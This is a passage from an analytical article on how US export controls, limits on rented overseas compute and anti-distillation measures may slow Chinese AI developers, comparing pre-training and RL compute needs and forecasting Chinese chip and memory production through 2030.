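Comparing developers over the coming year could help separate the two causes. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while other developers combine Nvidia and Chinese chips. If rented computing power is the main problem, Moonshot and Alibaba should slow down more than Z.ai and DeepSeek, which have worked with Huawei. ByteDance rents a lot of computing power abroad but says it doesn't distil, so a sudden slowdown there would point to chips as the cause.

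### Which stage of training suffers

Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that limits on rented computing power would have a major impact on the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. He expects measures against distillation to have an effect sooner, because developers use data from other models in post-training, including for the smaller updates they release between flagships.

Z.ai's releases partly fit this view. While GLM-5.5 was delayed, the company released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion weights. A developer short of chips can keep improving an old base model for some time. But the crackdown on distillation reportedly caused GLM-5.5's delay, so it can delay flagship models as well as interim updates.

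The size of the rental limit supports Chan's point about pre-training. The 750 H100s that could repeat R1-Zero's RL run in under six days would need about 14 months to pre-train a model the size of DeepSeek V4, if each GPU-hour yielded as much as it did for V3.

The difference in length reflects how little RL DeepSeek used for R1. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that spending on RL would grow until access to chips decided the outcome. His company competes with the Chinese developers, but his prediction that spending would grow has held up well. Hindustan Times reports that American companies now spend more than half of their computing power on RL and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024. If RL took as much GPU time as pre-training, the V4-sized model would need another 14 months on 750 H100s.

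Chan's distinction between pre-training and RL becomes less useful as RL uses more compute. A lost Blackwell cluster may be easier to replace for RL than for pre-training, because older and scattered chips can generate rollouts, but the developer still needs a great many of them.

The two pressures also make each other worse. A company that can no longer distil a skill has to teach it through its own RL, so it needs more chips just as the supply falls. The combined effect could be larger than separate forecasts would suggest. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Shanghai venture capitalist Bob Chen calls the combination a "total lockdown" in the short term.

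The second half of Amodei's argument, that chips decide the outcome, has less support so far. In mid-2026, the best Chinese models were only about four to seven months behind on most public measures, despite a 16-fold difference in computing power. If distillation explains most of that, efforts to prevent it should make the gap much larger within a year or so. If those efforts work and the gap still stays at six or seven months, computing power matters less than IFP's estimate implies.

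### The case that scarcity helps China

Critics of the controls argue that they give Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips and invent more efficient methods. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), by Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, points out that China's chip production sped up while the controls were in force. It says scarcity probably encouraged many of the efficient techniques that Chinese developers have published.

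Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, roughly double its share two years earlier, according to the broker Everbright Securities. The bank UBS expects Chinese manufacturers to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Alibaba says it is training the next generation of Qwen on its own chips, and Huawei now plans to release its Ascend 960DT in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

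Market share exaggerates the progress, though, because Chinese manufacturers gain share when Nvidia can't sell to China, even if they produce no more chips than before. IFP counted all the computing power in use, including older and rented chips, and expected American designs to provide about 65% of China's total in 2027. The two forecasts measure different things, so both could turn out to be right.

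It is also hard to say how much of the push for domestic chips comes from the controls, because Beijing wants self-sufficiency for its own reasons and blocked the H200 after Washington had agreed to allow it. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes a tradeoff that critics of the controls tend to leave out. When computing power is limited, Chinese companies have to choose between better models now and more resilience to sanctions later. For example, an engineer who is adapting training software to Ascend is not improving the next model.

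The models provide some support for the argument about efficiency. DeepSeek V4's small KV cache and MiniMax's more efficient attention both reduce the hardware that RL needs. Z.ai says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models three or four times its size, though this is the company's own claim. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Chan attributed China's focus on efficiency to several causes, including limited computing power, limited capital and government priorities, so export controls are only partly responsible for it.

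China's domestic chip industry is a stronger argument against the controls than the efficient methods are, because American companies gain nothing from it. Chan told VOA that he expects Chinese models to fall further behind the leading American ones in the near term, but that the shift to domestic hardware could make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

### A delay or a lasting gap

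Losing rented chips could delay China's supply of computing power much more than it delays Chinese models. ChinaTalk estimates how much later Chinese companies would reach a given amount of computing power in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Each ten percentage points of rented capacity that the new rule stops would add a little over a month to this delay by the end of 2028, so the six months in the article's title correspond to stopping roughly half of that capacity.

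The effect on models would probably be smaller. If Chinese developers lost every rented chip, and with them a third of their computing power for advanced training, the American advantage in computing power would grow by a factor of 1.5. That would add about two months to the American lead, by the rule derived from IFP's figures. Rebuilding the lost capacity would take about seven months if China's computing power doubled every year. These figures are averages, and a company that rented three quarters of its computing power would fall 6.5 months further behind.

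The rule may also restrict far less than its text suggests, partly because it exempts recommender systems. The largest data-centre operator in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from a single company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If officials read the exemption broadly, a great deal of capacity could be exempt. ChinaTalk also questions how firmly the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese companies are already looking for data centres in Europe and the US that they could use through local firms with no obvious ties to China.

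Whether the gap lasts depends mainly on how fast each side adds computing power after the initial loss. If both grow at the same rate, the lag in months stays constant. IFP expected China's total to grow 1.9-fold by 2027. If American computing power tripled over the same period, the predicted American lead would grow by about two months, or by about four if China lost all its rented chips and didn't replace them. A few years of such unequal growth would produce a much larger gap than any single rule would.

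Forecasts of Chinese chip production suggest that the difference in computing power will grow for several years. CFR, an American think tank, deliberately made generous assumptions that Huawei would produce 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Under those assumptions, Huawei's total computing power would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's expected output for 2026 at 1.6 million, so the real share could be lower.

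Memory is the immediate limit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled HBM. With only Chinese-made HBM, the figure could stay around 1% through 2028. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has started making HBM3, which South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. If that share rose quickly, it would be one of the best early signs that the gap is temporary, and the extra memory would help rollout generation in particular.

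Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030 as Chinese production grows. Huawei's chips would then become the main limit, since Epoch expects them to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's throughout that period.
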